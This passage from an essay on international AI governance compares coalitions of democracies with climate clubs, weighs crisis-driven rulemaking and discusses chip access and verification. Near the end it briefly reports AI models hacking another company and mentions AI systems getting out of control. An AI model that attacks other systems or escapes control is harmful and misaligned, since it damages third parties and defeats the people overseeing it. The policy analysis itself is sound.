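In *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (Toda Peace Institute, 2026), Ryan objects to Amodei's plan on the grounds that a coalition can't verify what happens in countries it excludes, and that people are less willing to obey rules they had no part in writing. Ryan points out that many developing countries are especially exposed to AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological weapons because their computer networks and health systems are weak. These countries appear in Amodei's proposal mainly as recipients of AI's benefits. Ryan wants the UN General Assembly to start work on verification, and a body with wider membership than any one coalition to have authority over the most dangerous systems.

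Supporters usually reply that a coalition can start small and open later. Amodei hopes that the whole world eventually joins. Trager and colleagues think a small group may be necessary for an early agreement. They add that such a group could help wider negotiations, because its members would have an alternative if those talks failed.

Climate policy provides some support for this. The UN adopted most of the Copenhagen Accord a year after a small group wrote it. But the Accord let each government choose its own target, and the coalitions that later grew large also demanded little of their members. No climate coalition has begun with strict rules and penalties and then persuaded most of the world to join. Later members of an AI coalition would have to either accept the founders' rules or renegotiate them, and the founders might not want to renegotiate.

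The objection matters more when the coalition needs outsiders to cooperate. Its members need no one's permission to refuse to sell chips, just as the EU could impose its border charge despite protests, but they can't inspect a data centre in a country that won't let them in.

A UN process would have difficulties too. The General Assembly can vote, unlike the climate conferences, but its resolutions generally don't bind governments. Ryan cites the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a model of broad participation, but the treaty recognises only five countries as nuclear-weapon states, so its members don't have equal rights.

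Trager and colleagues suggest a compromise in which countries with and without frontier AI would both have seats on the certifying organisation's board. This would give outsiders a say before the rules were fixed, but it would not guarantee their support. At Copenhagen, several governments rejected a text that their own blocs' representatives had helped to write.

### The case for preparing for a crisis

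In *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, Leicht doubts that governments will agree on serious rules before something goes wrong. The United States can regulate its own companies, so it needs little from other countries. Both great powers regard their best models as too valuable to show to inspectors, and middle powers have little to bargain with.

Leicht also thinks AI changes too fast for treaties. Negotiators might begin by discussing copyright and deepfakes, and then their leaders might start to care about weapons. The leaders would have little reason to keep compromises that officials had made under earlier priorities. The EU's AI Act nearly failed after a shift like this.

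Leicht therefore expects narrow deals in response to emergencies, and wants experts to write short texts that leaders could adopt at a crisis meeting. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) largely agree. They note that Chernobyl led to international rules on nuclear safety and the 2008 financial crisis led to new rules for banks. In their case studies, governments responded best when they already had institutions, experts and ways of monitoring the problem.

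Climate policy partly supports this view. The financial crisis helped make the G20's promise on fossil fuel subsidies possible, but the promise was vague, and governments responded to the 2022 energy crisis with new subsidies.

Leicht appears to have written before the American and Chinese governments agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents. That agreement is narrow, involves only two countries, and came two months after OpenAI's models hacked another company, so it fits the prediction fairly well.

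Waiting is dangerous because the first serious crisis could be too large to recover from. In *Why AGI is not like climate change* (2025), the blogger act65 argues that climate cooperation becomes easier as the damage becomes visible, but that visible damage from advanced AI may come too late. That depends on whether smaller accidents come first. Some already have, but it isn't clear that they have frightened governments enough to cooperate.

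### What AI coalitions have that climate coalitions lacked

Supporters of an AI coalition can reply that it would have advantages over climate clubs. A climate club has to threaten penalties unrelated to emissions, such as tariffs, whereas an AI coalition can withhold the chips that developers need to build dangerous systems. A country that refused to join would still find it harder to build them.

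AI also has fewer players to regulate. Belfield thinks international rules could concentrate on five to ten of the largest companies, whereas emissions come from billions of vehicles, buildings and farms. With so few players, governments could watch one another, as they did under the fur seal treaty. The countries that lead in AI would also benefit directly from safer systems, since an AI system that got out of control could easily damage the country that built it.

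Inspections would make it easier for rivals to cooperate. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) argues that the United States and China could make more safety commitments if each could check that the other was keeping them. The Major Economies Forum never had a comparable way to check its members' commitments.

These advantages may not last. In May 2026 Anthropic argued that democracies have a substantial lead in computing power, but other countries are trying to build their own chip industries. If they succeed, r in the joining condition above would rise and the loss from exclusion would shrink. So governments that want to use chip access to get other countries to accept safety rules have a reason to start before the next crisis, though they would first have to accept those rules for their own companies.
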